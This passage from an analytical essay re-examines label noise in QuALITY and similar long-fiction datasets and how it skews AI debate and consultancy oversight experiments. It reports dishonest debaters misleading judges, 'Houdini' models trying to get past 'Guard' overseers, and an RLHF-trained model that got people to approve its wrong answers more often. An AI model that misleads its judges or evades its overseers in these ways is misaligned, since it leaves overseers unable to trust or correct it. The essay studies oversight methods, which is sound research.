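After each debate, the participants saw the official answer and filled in a form. One question asked the debaters whether, knowing the full story, they thought this answer was actually correct, on a scale from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right). A 3 meant that the question was disputable, with each answer equally favoured. Debaters gave a 3 in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%.

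Michael and colleagues used these ratings to estimate an accuracy ceiling of about 92.5%. They counted each 3 as a 50% chance of a correct answer but don't explain how they counted the 2s. The table shows a reconstruction of their calculation.

| Rating | Share of ratings | Chance that a perfect judge matches the official answer | Contribution to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 87% | 100% | 87 points |
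| 3 | 10% | 50% | 5 points |
| 2 | 1% | Between 0% and 50% | 0 to 0.5 points |
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 92 to 92.5 points |

A debater who gives a 2 thinks the other option is probably better. A judge who agreed would choose that option and lose the credit, so it is simplest to count a 2 as zero, like a 1. The ceiling is then 92%, as in the earlier example with 3% wrong labels and 10% ties. Getting exactly 92.5% requires counting each 2 as a tie, but the extra half point could also come from rounding. If 1s and 2s both count as zero, the published percentages are consistent with any ceiling from about 91% to 93%.

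The calculation also counts every question rated 4 as sound. A debater may give a 4 because the official answer is better but not perfect, which does no harm, or because they still have some doubt that it is right. Michael and colleagues don't report how many 4s there were. If 4s made up 20% of the ratings and the official answer was wrong for one in ten of those, the ceiling would fall by 2 points.

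The debaters were in some ways better placed than QuALITY's validators to find a bad label, because one had spent the whole debate looking for evidence against the official answer and the other had to reply to that evidence. But they were not neutral. Someone who had just lost while defending the distractor might call the question disputable, while someone less invested might defer to the official answer on the screen. The published figures combine both debaters' ratings, so they don't show whether those assigned the distractor gave lower ratings than their opponents.

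The figures are also shares of ratings rather than questions. If both debaters always agreed on whether an answer deserved a rating of 3 or lower, 13% of debates would have had a disputed label. If they never both gave such a rating, 26% would have, and one debater in each of those debates would have accepted the answer. Either way, many of these readers doubted answers that three or five validators had all agreed on.

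### Why the ceiling may be higher

Michael and colleagues think the true ceiling may be above 92.5%, because participants could sometimes guess the intended answer even when they did not believe it was correct. The best judges' results weakly support this. The top two judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. If the ceiling were 92.5% and the debates were independent, two judges who always found the truth would have only about a 6% chance of matching all 36 official answers. With a ceiling of 96%, the chance would be 23%. However, these two judges were singled out after their results were known, and someone in a group of 19 is likely to be lucky. They may also have happened to judge few disputable questions.

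### Why judges were wrong

Michael and colleagues reviewed each session in which the judge had chosen the wrong answer and tagged it with one or more causes. They report percentages, which are consistent with totals of 24 mistaken debates and 25 mistaken consultancies. The table converts the main percentages into counts. The columns add up to more than 24 and 25 because a session could have several tags.

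| Cause | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| The honest expert did not present important evidence when needed | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
| The dishonest expert played to the judge's false intuition | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| The judge stopped after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
| The honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 5 (21%) | 0 |
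| The judge misread the question | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
| Bad question | 3 (13%) | 1 (4%) |
| The question depended on slight differences in meaning | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| The answer required large guesses beyond the text | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 13 (52%) |

Bad questions, meaning those with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong official answer, were a minor cause of mistakes in both protocols. In most of the mistaken debates, the participants could have done something better, such as finding a stronger quotation or waiting for another round.

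The most common problem in consultancy was missing evidence. Michael and colleagues print several sessions on the question of why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to two Cubans. The official answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the other option is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. When Pashkov offers the weapons, he says he favours "any disturbance close to the United States", which supports the second option. But he pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table and later leaves it in a stolen car to incriminate them.

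In the human debate, the debater defending the official answer quoted the lines about the invoice, and the judge ended with 99% on that answer. In the human consultancy, the consultant defended the other option. When the judge asked for the best evidence against it, the consultant quoted a report of the Cubans' arrest but stopped just before they complain that "a fat little Russian" has framed them. After making many more requests, the judge put 60% on the wrong answer. Some readers might call the question disputable, since a spy can want both a scapegoat and trouble for the Americans, but the judge in the consultancy never had the evidence needed to weigh the two motives.

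### Fewer bad questions than the ratings predict

The debaters' ratings suggest that labels caused more mistakes than the tags indicate. If 3% of labels were wrong and 10% of questions were ties, a judge who is right about 90% of the time on sound questions would be marked wrong because of the labels in about 12 of 154 debates, which is half of the 24 mistakes. But only three mistakes were tagged as bad questions, or at most six if we include those that involved slight differences in meaning or large guesses.

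One explanation is that judges matched the official answer on most of the questions that debaters had rated 3, either because that answer was slightly better or because the judges guessed what the writer intended. If wrong or debatable official answers caused only six mistakes, the highest accuracy judges could reach would be about 96%.

The tags may also have missed some contestable answers. The definition of a bad question covers answers that are plainly wrong, not ones that are arguable, and a more obvious fault may have drawn attention away from the official answer. For example, Michael and colleagues print a debate about a narrator who has killed a man named Peter. The official answer is that he feels emotional about the killing despite being logical, and the other option is that cold logic has won him over completely. One debater quoted a tear running down the narrator's cheek, and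 the other quoted his statement that something inside him was dead. The judge chose cold logic after a single round, and they present this as an example of stopping too soon. Stopping so early was certainly a mistake, but a reader of the whole story might also find the question debatable.

### Removing the bad questions

Deleting the mistakes tagged as bad questions is a simple way to correct the results. Without the three tagged debates, debate accuracy rises from 84.4% (130 of 154) to 86.1% (130 of 151). Without the one tagged consultancy, consultancy accuracy rises from 74.0% (71 of 96) to 74.7% (71 of 95). Debate's advantage grows from 10.5 to 11.4 percentage points.

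This calculation is biased because Michael and colleagues tagged only the sessions in which the judge was wrong. If judges guessed on 20 questions that had no true option, they would match the official answer about ten times. Deleting the ten misses and keeping the ten lucky matches would make the judges look perfect on questions they could not have answered. Such deletions can only raise a protocol's accuracy, and they raise it most where bad questions produced the most misses. The p-value would also fall, from 0.04 to about 0.025, but this would not be stronger evidence, because only failures were deleted.

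A fair correction would remove every bad question, including those on which judges were scored as correct. Someone who did not know the verdicts could reread the stories and choose which questions to drop. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released material from the experiment that other researchers could start from, in *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*.

The tags are also too few to show that bad questions did more harm in debates than in consultancies. Reclassifying one debate would change the debate figure from 13% to 8% or 17%, compared with 4% for consultancies. If the four bad questions were spread at random among the 49 mistakes, a split at least as unlikely as three to one would occur about 35% of the time. The percentages also exaggerate the contrast because they are shares of mistakes, and judges made fewer mistakes per debate than per consultancy. Mistakes tagged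 as bad questions made up 1.9% of all debates and 1.0% of all consultancies.

### Correcting for the noise instead

A second estimate uses the debaters' ratings and doesn't depend on which mistakes were tagged. With a ceiling of 92.5%, evenly spread label noise would shrink every difference to 0.85 of its true size. Dividing by 0.85 gives the last row of the table.

| Estimate | Debate | Consultancy | Difference |
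|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 84.4% | 74.0% | 10.5 points |
| Without mistakes tagged as bad questions | 86.1% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |
| Corrected for a ceiling of 92.5% | 90.5% | 78.2% | 12.3 points |

Michael and colleagues describe debate as only 8.5 points short of the ceiling. By the corrected estimate, judges were 9.5 points short of perfect accuracy on sound questions. Faulty labels therefore account for part of debate's apparent failure, but judges would probably still have been wrong about one time in ten with perfect labels.

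If the ceiling is 96%, the corrected difference is about 11.4 points, the same as the estimate from deleting the tagged mistakes. The choice of method therefore changes the estimate of debate's advantage by only a point or two, far less than the sampling error. Dividing by 0.85 widens the confidence interval as well as increasing the difference, so the interval now runs from about 0 to 25 points, and the evidence that debate is better is no stronger than before.

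The correction assumes that labels were equally noisy in both protocols. The questions were not all the same, so consultancies may by chance have had more bad ones. But this would explain the whole difference only if the ceiling for consultancies were about 80%, which would require, for example, 3% wrong labels and 35% ties. The tags are not evidence of such a high rate, since only three tags among the 25 mistaken consultancies indicate a bad question, a slight difference in meaning or a large guess.

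### A debate in which both answers were false

In the debate about the two doctors, a bad question produced a correct score. The story is Nourse's *RX* (1957), in which Sam Jenkins, the Red Doctor, and Wally Stone, the Green Doctor, answer an emergency call from a hostile planet. The question asks for the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors, in that order. The official answer was "Unknown", and the best distractor was "Blood, Brain".

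Nourse gives the specialties in a paragraph about the patrol service. Its doctors belong to the Red and Green services, which represent "the ancient Earthly arts of medicine and surgery". He twice calls Stone "the surgeon". When Jenkins jokingly suggests that Stone operate on the patient, Stone declines, saying "this is a medical case and it's all yours". A reader who missed the first passage could still have worked out the answer from these other details.

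Surprisingly, this question passed the unanimity filter, so at least three validators must have read the story and chosen "Unknown". The main clue is half a sentence of background in a long paragraph, which is easy to forget by the end of the story. Validators who didn't remember any specialties would have chosen "Unknown". Michael and colleagues print only two of the four original options, so the true answer may have been one of the others. In that case, the original question had a gold-label error, and cutting it to two options left the judge with no true answer to choose.

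The judge began at 50% for each option. The debater assigned to "Blood, Brain" immediately said that both were wrong, quoted the line about medicine and surgery, and then suggested that the question's writer might have thought blood was Jenkins's specialty. The debater admitted that the evidence linking Stone to the brain was thinner.

In the other opening statement, the opponent claimed that nothing in the story connected Stone with brains, which was fair, and that the doctors had no specialties and shared their work equally, which was false. The judge stayed at 50% and asked for another round. The first debater pointed out the false claim and quoted Stone's remark about a medical case. But the debater's only argument for linking Stone to the brain was that the brain is separate from the blood and would make a natural contrast. The opponent said that the doctors were dividing the work unequally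 only because this case was unusual.

The judge, "deeply confused" by this point, reasoned that if "Blood, Brain" was wrong, the answer was presumably "Unknown" by default, and gave "Unknown" a 60% probability. Under the logarithmic rule, the debater who had quoted the real specialties scored about −1.32, and the one who had denied that they existed scored about −0.74.

The judge's decision was a sensible prediction of the answer key but a false conclusion about the story, even though the first debater had quoted the truth in the opening statement. The judge had no way to record a belief that the doctors practised medicine and surgery. In the debate format that Irving, Christiano and Amodei originally proposed, debaters choose their own answers, so one of them could have defended "medicine and surgery". Michael and colleagues assigned the answers instead.

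The judge was scored as correct, so this debate counted as one of the 130 successes and could not appear among the three mistakes tagged as bad questions.

### Predicting the marked answer

Michael and colleagues told judges, and GPT-4 when it acted as a debater, that the judge's task was to predict which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. They chose this instruction over the original proposal's rule that a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. They expected even skilled human debaters to misread a story occasionally, and a judge can't always tell whether a false claim was a lie. Judges were therefore free to decide how much a false statement should count, though in practice they usually turned against anyone caught in an obvious lie. The instruction also gave every question a definite right answer, which the judge's probabilities could be scored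 against.

The best way to predict the question writer's answer to a sound question is to find out what happens in the story, but when the answer is disputed, knowing how people write distractors may help more than a quotation. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this, describing debates on such questions as judgments about what the writer had in mind and what mistakes the writer might have made.

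This could have affected the comparison with consultancy if having two debaters made the writer's intention easier to guess. At the extreme, judges would choose the official answer to every tied question after debates but to only half of them after consultancies. If 10% of questions were tied, this would account for 5 points of debate's 10.5-point advantage. There is no evidence that anything so extreme happened, and in the debate about the doctors, the speculation about the writer came from the debater defending the unofficial answer. But we can't tell from the measured difference how much of debate's advantage came from discovering facts and how much from guessing intentions.

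An experiment could ask judges for two probabilities, one that the story supports an answer and one that the answer is official. It could also let them say that neither option is true. The judge of the doctors' debate could then have accepted "medicine and surgery" as true to the story and still predicted that "Unknown" was the official answer.

Another approach uses questions whose answers do not depend on a reader's judgment. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a later experiment on code and logic tasks, chosen partly because a program could verify the answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested AI debaters with human judges on factual claims about COVID-19, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Judges' accuracy was 70.1% after debates and 60.0% after consultancies. The difference is about as large as in the 2023 experiment, although these judges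 started with their own beliefs about the claims. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 points during debates and fell by 1.4 points during consultancies.

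## Debates between language models on QuALITY

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts in the 2023 experiment, judges were about equally accurate after debates and consultancies. Soon afterwards, Khan and colleagues found a clear benefit from debate. They used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and had each debater write 16 versions of an argument. Another copy of the model, which had not seen the story, picked the most persuasive one. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but later experiments reused the questions and much of the design.

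A debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. Consultants could write 300 words at a time, so both protocols produced about the same amount of text. The judges, either people or language models, chose between the gold label and the best distractor without seeing the story. A program checked every quotation against the story, and judges were told to trust only quotations that matched.

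### How Khan and colleagues filtered the questions

Khan and colleagues used questions about Project Gutenberg science fiction that most speed validators had answered incorrectly. They kept a question only if the writer's label matched the gold label and every untimed validator had chosen that label and called the question answerable and unambiguous. They excluded questions that needed very little context. For the experiments with human judges, they also read each question with its two remaining options and removed questions that no longer made sense, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

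The condition on the writer's label removes questions on which the validators all chose the same answer over the writer's. It misses questions on which the writer and the validators made the same mistake or preferred the same debatable answer.

Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate research partly because its validators' ratings let researchers avoid unanswerable questions. They also found that models told to defend a wrong answer often conceded on other datasets, such as the exam questions in MMLU, but did so less often with QuALITY's best distractors. They give this as another reason to use QuALITY, and attribute it partly to stories being "ambiguous enough" for models to argue the wrong side. A distractor that a model will readily defend is useful for debate, but it may also be a reasonable answer.

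### Results with model and human judges

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | Not measured |

The human scores for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgements by 21 people on 47 questions. The 60% comes from a separate experiment with only 24 questions, so it may not be a good estimate of how well people would have guessed on the other 47.

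Debate beat consultancy by 22 points with the model judge and by 10 points with human judges. Label noise that is evenly spread shrinks such differences, so it can't explain why debate did better.

### Label noise and misreading in the 92.5% score

GPT-4-Turbo disagreed with 7.5% of the official answers even when it could read the whole story. Some of these disagreements may have been the model's mistakes and others errors in the dataset. The table shows how the 7.5 percentage points would divide between the two under different accuracy ceilings, assuming that the noise is evenly spread and that the judge matches the official answer in half of the ties.

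| Accuracy ceiling | Points lost to labels | Points lost to misreading | True accuracy on sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 7.5 | 92.5% |
| 98% | 2 | 5.5 | 94.3% |
| 96% | 4 | 3.5 | 96.2% |
| 92.5% | 7.5 | 0 | 100% |

The last row uses the ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated from their debaters' ratings. That ceiling happens to equal GPT-4-Turbo's score, but it is an estimate of the best possible score on a different set of questions. If it applied here, GPT-4-Turbo would have answered every sound question correctly, which is hard to believe of a model from 2023.

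Combining human judges' answers gives better evidence. Several people judged debates about each of the 47 questions. When Khan and colleagues added up the confidence these judges had placed in each option, the official answer came out ahead on 95% to 98% of the questions, or all but one or two. If many of the official answers had been clearly wrong, the debaters defending the correct answers should have won more often.

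This evidence favours a ceiling of at least 96%, but 47 questions is a small sample. If combined judges would reject 7.5% of the labels in a larger pool, a random sample of 47 would still include at most one such label about 12% of the time. The 47 questions had also passed the check by hand, which may have removed some bad ones. Combined judges could also agree on a wrong label if the debates made it easy to guess what the question writer had intended.

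A middle row of the table therefore seems most likely, with problems in the labels accounting for perhaps 2 to 4 of the missing 7.5 points. Rereading the relevant stories could improve this guess. The model judge answered each question twice, with the options in both orders. If it rejected the official answer both times, the label is worth checking. If it changed its answer, the two options may be equally good, or the model may have favoured whichever option was in a particular position.

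### Measured and assumed top scores

The three scores used to calculate performance gap recovered should come from the same questions. Khan and colleagues tested model judges on both the 47 human questions and a larger set of 400. They don't say which set produced the 92.5% or the more exact debate score of 75.6%.

These two percentages probably come from the larger set. The judge gave 800 answers there, two per question, and 740 and 605 correct answers would produce the two percentages. No whole number of correct answers out of 94 rounds to either. The uninformed score of 48% could come from either set.

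| Judge and top score | Gap recovered by consultancy | Gap recovered by debate |
|---|---|---|
| Model, measured top score of 92.5% | 13% | 62% |
| Model, assumed top score of 100% | 12% | 53% |
| Human, borrowed top score of 89% | 62% | 97% |
| Human, assumed top score of 100% | 45% | 70% |

Khan and colleagues calculated 60% for the model judge on the 400 questions, which suggests that its uninformed score on them was closer to 50%. With either uninformed score, assuming a top score of 100% would make debate look about nine points less effective.

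The choice of top score matters much more for human judges. A debate seems almost as good as reading the story if the top score is 89%, but it leaves nearly a third of the gap unclosed if the top score is 100%.

Khan and colleagues took the 89% accuracy of Pang and colleagues' readers as a lower bound because their own question filter was stricter. Those readers answered questions on which some validators disagreed, which are presumably harder and more likely to have doubtful labels. They also chose among four options instead of two, so they had more wrong answers to choose from.

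The combined judgements support this reasoning. Judges who had not read the story scored up to 98% when their judgements were combined, and reading the story should inform a person at least as much as several debates about it. If 89% were the top score, these judges would have recovered 131% of the gap. If the top score is 98%, a single judge recovers 74% of the gap after a debate, or 79% if the uninformed score on these questions was really 50%.

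### Choosing judges without the answer key

Khan and colleagues began with 30 human judges and kept 21. During a week of training, the judges answered easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answers. They then judged hard story questions without feedback. The researchers removed the quarter of judges who agreed least with the others, and anyone whose written explanations were poor.

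The judges could instead have been chosen by comparing their answers with the gold labels. But debate is supposed to work on questions that nobody can mark, where the supervisors of a more capable AI system would have no answer key.

Selecting judges on agreement rather than gold labels also kept label errors from affecting the selection. Gold labels would have slightly favoured judges who shared the mistakes of QuALITY's writers and validators. But selecting on agreement can remove someone who is right, as it could with QuALITY's own validators. The choice of method would have made little difference, because the researchers later found that accuracy ranked the judges in much the same order.

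In the main experiment, too, the judges never found out whether their answers matched the gold label, so unlike Michael and colleagues' participants, they had little chance to learn what kind of answer QuALITY's writers tended to prefer.

### The 161 wrong judgements

Human judges rejected the official answer in 161 of the 953 judgements (12% of debates and 22% of consultancies). Khan and colleagues read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and sorted the mistakes into 13 categories, none of which is for a wrong official answer or a faulty question.

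The category closest to wrong or debatable official answers is answers that require large inferences or guesses beyond the text. These contributed to 14% of the mistaken debates and 4% of the mistaken consultancies. Another 26% of the mistaken debates involved an answer that was difficult to demonstrate with quotations. Answers of either kind could be debatable, but they could also be sound answers that a careful reader has to infer.

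The researchers had no category for faulty questions, so they must have counted any mistake caused by a wrong label under another heading. The most common cause of mistakes in debates, at 67%, was that the debater defending the official answer chose poor quotations. A debater defending a false answer would also seem to choose poor quotations, because the story contains no good ones. Khan and colleagues write that the story often contained a quotation that would have settled the matter, so wrong labels cannot explain most of these cases. They could explain some, and in those the researchers would have blamed the debater for a fault in the dataset.

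A few wrong labels could have had a large effect because the judges shared so few questions. The published percentages imply roughly 490 debates, or about ten per question, with about 60 mistakes. If one label was wrong and every judge chose the correct answer, that question alone would produce about ten of those mistakes and lower debate's measured accuracy by about two percentage points. The lack of an error category for wrong labels doesn't show that the labels were correct, and without one, the affected debates can't be removed from the results. A better check would be to find the questions on which most judges rejected the official answer and reread those stories.

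### Later experiments with model judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on nine tasks, including QuALITY. They sampled 128 questions for each task, drawing the QuALITY ones from Khan and colleagues' set of 400. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and four models of different strengths were the judges. The judges also answered with the full text, and all four did best that way.

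Measuring the top score separately for each judge avoids comparing a weak judge with a strong reader. However, with 128 questions, a single label accounts for 0.8 points, and a score near 90% has a margin of error of about five points, which is too large to distinguish a ceiling of 96% from one of 100%.

Kenton and colleagues praise QuALITY's "high answerability" but didn't include it in their analysis of judges' mistakes. They studied 12 debates that judges got wrong on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and 12 on PrOntoQA, which contains computer-generated logic problems. In half of the TruthfulQA cases, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited this. None of the PrOntoQA mistakes had that cause, and 11 came from the judge's faulty logic. The share of mistakes caused by ambiguity can therefore differ greatly between datasets, and it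 remains unknown for QuALITY.

In another experiment, a model chose which answer to defend. On QuALITY and two other tasks with hidden texts, it chose the official answer 88% of the time. Judges were much better at rejecting the other 12% of its choices when an opponent argued against the model. Questions with wrong official answers would tend to fall in this 12%, because a model that reads well will reject those answers. If 3% of official answers were wrong and the model chose the correct answer in nearly all of those cases, about a quarter of its "incorrect" choices would be correct. A judge who accepted them would count as misled.

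In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate against copies of itself. They tested it on 433 questions from QuALITY-HARD and do not describe a unanimity filter, so their labels are probably noisier than Khan and colleagues'. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was right after 77% of debates and 68% of consultancies with one consultant. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

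Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with several kinds of consultancy but not with a judge who could read the story, so the 77% accuracy with debate is hard to interpret. If uninformed judges score 50% and judges who can read the story score 100%, debate closes 54% of the gap between them. If the top score is instead 89%, the figure Khan and colleagues borrowed, debate closes 69% of the gap.

Their analysis by difficulty has a similar problem to QuALITY-HARD. They counted a question as easy if an early version of the debater chose to defend the official answer, so a question with a wrong label is likely to count as hard. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 9 points on both easy and hard questions. If 6% of the hard questions had wrong labels and another 20% were ties, the true advantage on hard questions would be about 13 points.

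Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used QuALITY to study training on human ratings instead of debate. Their model chose one of two options and argued for it. People then had three minutes to consult the story and decide which option was correct. After the model was trained, people approved its answers more often, although the answers were barely more accurate.

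The main measure was how often people approved the model's wrong answers, which rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one training method and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Wen and colleagues treated the gold label as the truth and counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. If the model answered that Tessa had repaired the ship and the gold label was "Brandt", a person who agreed with the model would count as misled.

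Questions with wrong labels can be overrepresented among those the model got "wrong" twice. Suppose that 3% of labels are wrong, the model finds the truth 70% of the time both before and after training, and its mistakes are independent. Wrong labels would then make up about 14% of the group. Even if approval on those questions had risen from 0% to 100%, this would explain only 14 of the 24 points. If the model was less accurate, wrong labels would explain even less. Wrong labels alone are therefore very unlikely to explain the rise in people's approval of false answers.

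| Experiment | Questions | Top score | Description of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Hard science fiction questions with unanimous validators | 92.5% measured for a model, 89% borrowed for people | Validators' ratings help to exclude unanswerable questions |
| Kenton and colleagues | 128 of Khan and colleagues' 400 | Measured for each judge | "High answerability" |
| Arnesen and colleagues | 433 from QuALITY-HARD | None | Treated as correct |
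| Wen and colleagues | 250 chosen at random | 100% assumed | Set by three to five readers without time limits |

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) bases its debates on those of Kenton and colleagues and includes QuALITY among its tasks. It studies how performance changes as models become more capable, both in the role of a "Guard" that oversees and in that of a "Houdini" that tries to get past the Guard. On QuALITY, more capable models did better as Guards but about the same as Houdinis.

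Label noise is a particular problem for this kind of research. It would cap the accuracy of even a Guard that always found the truth, and a researcher might mistake the resulting plateau for a limit on oversight. The strongest models would be the most affected because they make the fewest mistakes of their own.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues as evidence that judges do worse with a consultant who is wrong half the time than with two debaters. Evenly spread label noise would not change this ranking, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the individual scores.

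*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats a different criticism of QuALITY by Kenton and colleagues, which correcting every label would not resolve. The debaters know more than the judge only because they can read the story, whereas future AI systems may also reason better and have more knowledge and creativity.

### What wrong labels would teach a model

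Khan and colleagues trained one of their judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on 569 samples from Michael and colleagues' human debates, using the official answers as labels. When trained to predict only the answer, it became about as accurate as Claude 2.1, a stronger Anthropic model that had not been given this training. Training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it less accurate.

If 3% of the labels were wrong, about 17 of the 569 samples would have trained the judge to side with a debater whom the story contradicts. Unrelated mistakes would probably do little harm, since hundreds of other samples would have trained it to do the opposite. A consistent pattern of mistakes would be worse. If the official answers tended to follow the obvious reading whenever people overlooked a subtle clue, the judge would learn to give subtle clues too little weight, and its score on other QuALITY questions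 might rise as a result.

Individual labels matter more when a model learns from only a few examples. Khan and colleagues put completed debates and their official answers into the judge's instructions, and found that two to four examples helped the stronger judges. Debates that human judges had got wrong worked as well as other debates up to four examples, although the researchers had expected them to be especially instructive. With more than four of them, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy began to fall.

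Wrong labels may have contributed to this fall, though the researchers didn't test this. If bad questions were as common as Michael and colleagues found among their mistaken debates (3 in 24), a set of eight examples would include at least one about two thirds of the time.

Arnesen and colleagues used the judge's confidence as the reward when training their debaters, so a wrong gold label can affect the measured accuracy but not what the debaters learn. A debater that defends "Tessa" and convinces the judge by quoting the night scene earns a high reward, even though the gold label is "Brandt". If the reward depended on the judge choosing the gold label, the debaters could earn more by leaving the night scene out.

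The judge was trained on human verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues estimate that about 10% of these were incorrect, which is probably a higher error rate than that of the gold labels. But if a person sees the night scene quoted and chooses "Tessa", that verdict is a good training example, even though it doesn't match the answer key.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way to produce the rewards used to train a model. A weak judge assesses a stronger model's proposed answer after reading a critic's argument about it. Researchers still need reliable answers to check whether these rewards are accurate. If a label is wrong, they will count a correct reward as a mistake and may change the judge until it rewards the wrong answer.

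## Other long-fiction datasets and what re-checking answers finds

QuALITY's official answers come from a vote among people who had just read an unfamiliar story. Other researchers have asked people about novels they already knew, had experts review each answer, or used a language model to correct an older dataset. Their published checks give some idea of how many doubtful answers each method leaves.

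### Readers who already know the book

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) has 2,305 questions about 89 novels. The question writers were mostly students of English literature, and they wrote about novels they had read. They supplied each correct answer and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 wrote three incorrect options. Three of the researchers then checked every question, rewrote incorrect options that were too close to the correct one, and kept 79.4% of the questions. The 20.6% they dropped is not an error rate, because it also includes questions that were unclear or too easy for language models.

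Wang and colleagues had students answer 100 of the multiple-choice questions, all about novels the students had read but had not written questions about. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.946 between the students' answers and the official ones. Two people choosing at random among four options would agree 25% of the time, so this kappa means the students matched the official answer on about 96 of the 100 questions.

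The incorrect options may have made agreement easier. QuALITY's writers earned more when hurried readers chose a wrong answer, so they had a reason to make the incorrect options tempting. The ones GPT-4 wrote seem to have been weaker. GPT-4 scored 46.9% on the test without options and 71.8% with them. Random guessing on the questions it missed would have raised its score to only about 60%, so it could probably rule out some of the options.

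About a fifth of NovelQA's questions are about how often something happens, such as how many times Kitty kisses Walter in *The Painted Veil*. These questions are less open to interpretation than questions about motives, but a question writer who misses one instance will record the wrong number, and a checker has to search the whole novel to find the error. Wang and colleagues keep the official answers private so that models can't learn them, which also prevents other researchers from checking them.

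*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of true and false claims instead of multiple-choice questions. Its dataset, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. The false claim in each pair changes a detail of the true one. The 23 people who wrote the pairs had read the books and explained their labels. Other readers of the same books checked 152 claims and agreed with 148 of the labels, or 97.4%. Two of the researchers then reviewed every pair and resolved any claims that seemed subjective or incorrect.

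Some of NoCha's labels still depend on inference. One claim, officially true, describes a ghost called Clover as benevolent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected it because the novel never calls Clover benevolent outright, while Karpinska and colleagues point to Clover's kindness towards the heroine. A reader could dispute the adjective. Another claim is that a character called John was the father of Emily's child. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected it because the father seemed uncertain, but the model missed a later passage in which John tells the child's daughter that he is her grandfather.

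A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly, so a perfect reader gets no credit for a pair with one wrong official label. If 2% of the claims had wrong labels, each in a different pair, a perfect reader would score 96%.

### Expert review

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 four-option questions about many kinds of long document. Only 72 are about fiction: 30 about literary novels, 22 about detective novels and 20 about the order of events in a novel. Students and graduates of leading universities chose documents they had read or used, wrote the questions, and supplied an official answer with evidence for each. An expert then tried each question, looked at the official answer and evidence, and decided whether the answer was objective and fully correct.

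The experts could give up after 15 minutes, although the median text for the literary questions had 72,000 words. They answered only 47% of those questions correctly, so they must often have relied on the question writer's evidence when they approved an answer. A quotation the question writer picked may look convincing even if another chapter contradicts it.

As a final check, Bai and colleagues examined 70 questions from the whole dataset. They checked the answers against the supplied evidence instead of reading the whole documents, and counted any ambiguity or reliance on subjective judgement as a fault. They found 68 questions completely correct and estimated an error rate of about 3%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 10%. A random sample of 70 would include only about ten questions on fiction, so the result is weak evidence about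 fiction.

Before the expert review, three language models tried each question, and the writer had to revise it if all three were right. A question with a wrong label would usually pass this test, because a model that understood the text would choose another answer. Writers also earned an extra 50 yuan if at least two models failed and the expert could not solve the question within 10 minutes. This bonus rewarded hard questions, but it would also reward wrong labels that the expert missed.

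### Corrections by a language model

NarrativeQA, a 2018 dataset, contains questions about books and film scripts that require short written answers. Annotators wrote the questions from plot summaries. In *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) cleaned up the book portion of its test set. For 8 of the 177 books, the summary did not match the text, so readers could not answer the questions from the book. These 320 questions made up 6% of the test questions about books.

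Bonomo and colleagues removed the mismatched books, along with plays and works that were not narratives. They then had Claude 3.5 Haiku compare the remaining 4,223 questions and their answers with the summaries and correct any faults. It changed 1,608, or 38%. Many of the changes only reworded questions or answers that were already acceptable, so this figure is not an error rate either.

Two of the researchers also judged 583 of the original questions. They seem to have accepted 80% and 85% of the questions, and between 75% and 87% of the answers. They counted misspelled names and bad grammar as faults, so many of the rejected items probably would not have misled anyone. The researchers describe their agreement as excellent and report an average kappa of 0.83, but the values in their table average 0.71.

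They then checked 176 of Claude's changes. About 95% were correct when Claude had changed only the question or only the answer, but only 65% were correct when it had changed both, so they discarded all 308 such cases. LiteraryQA still contains well over a thousand questions in which Claude changed one part. If 4% to 5% of those are wrong, at least 50 faulty questions remain. Errors in the summaries could also survive, because Claude never compared the answers with the books.

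The table compares the checks on the four datasets.

| Dataset | Format | Agreement | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
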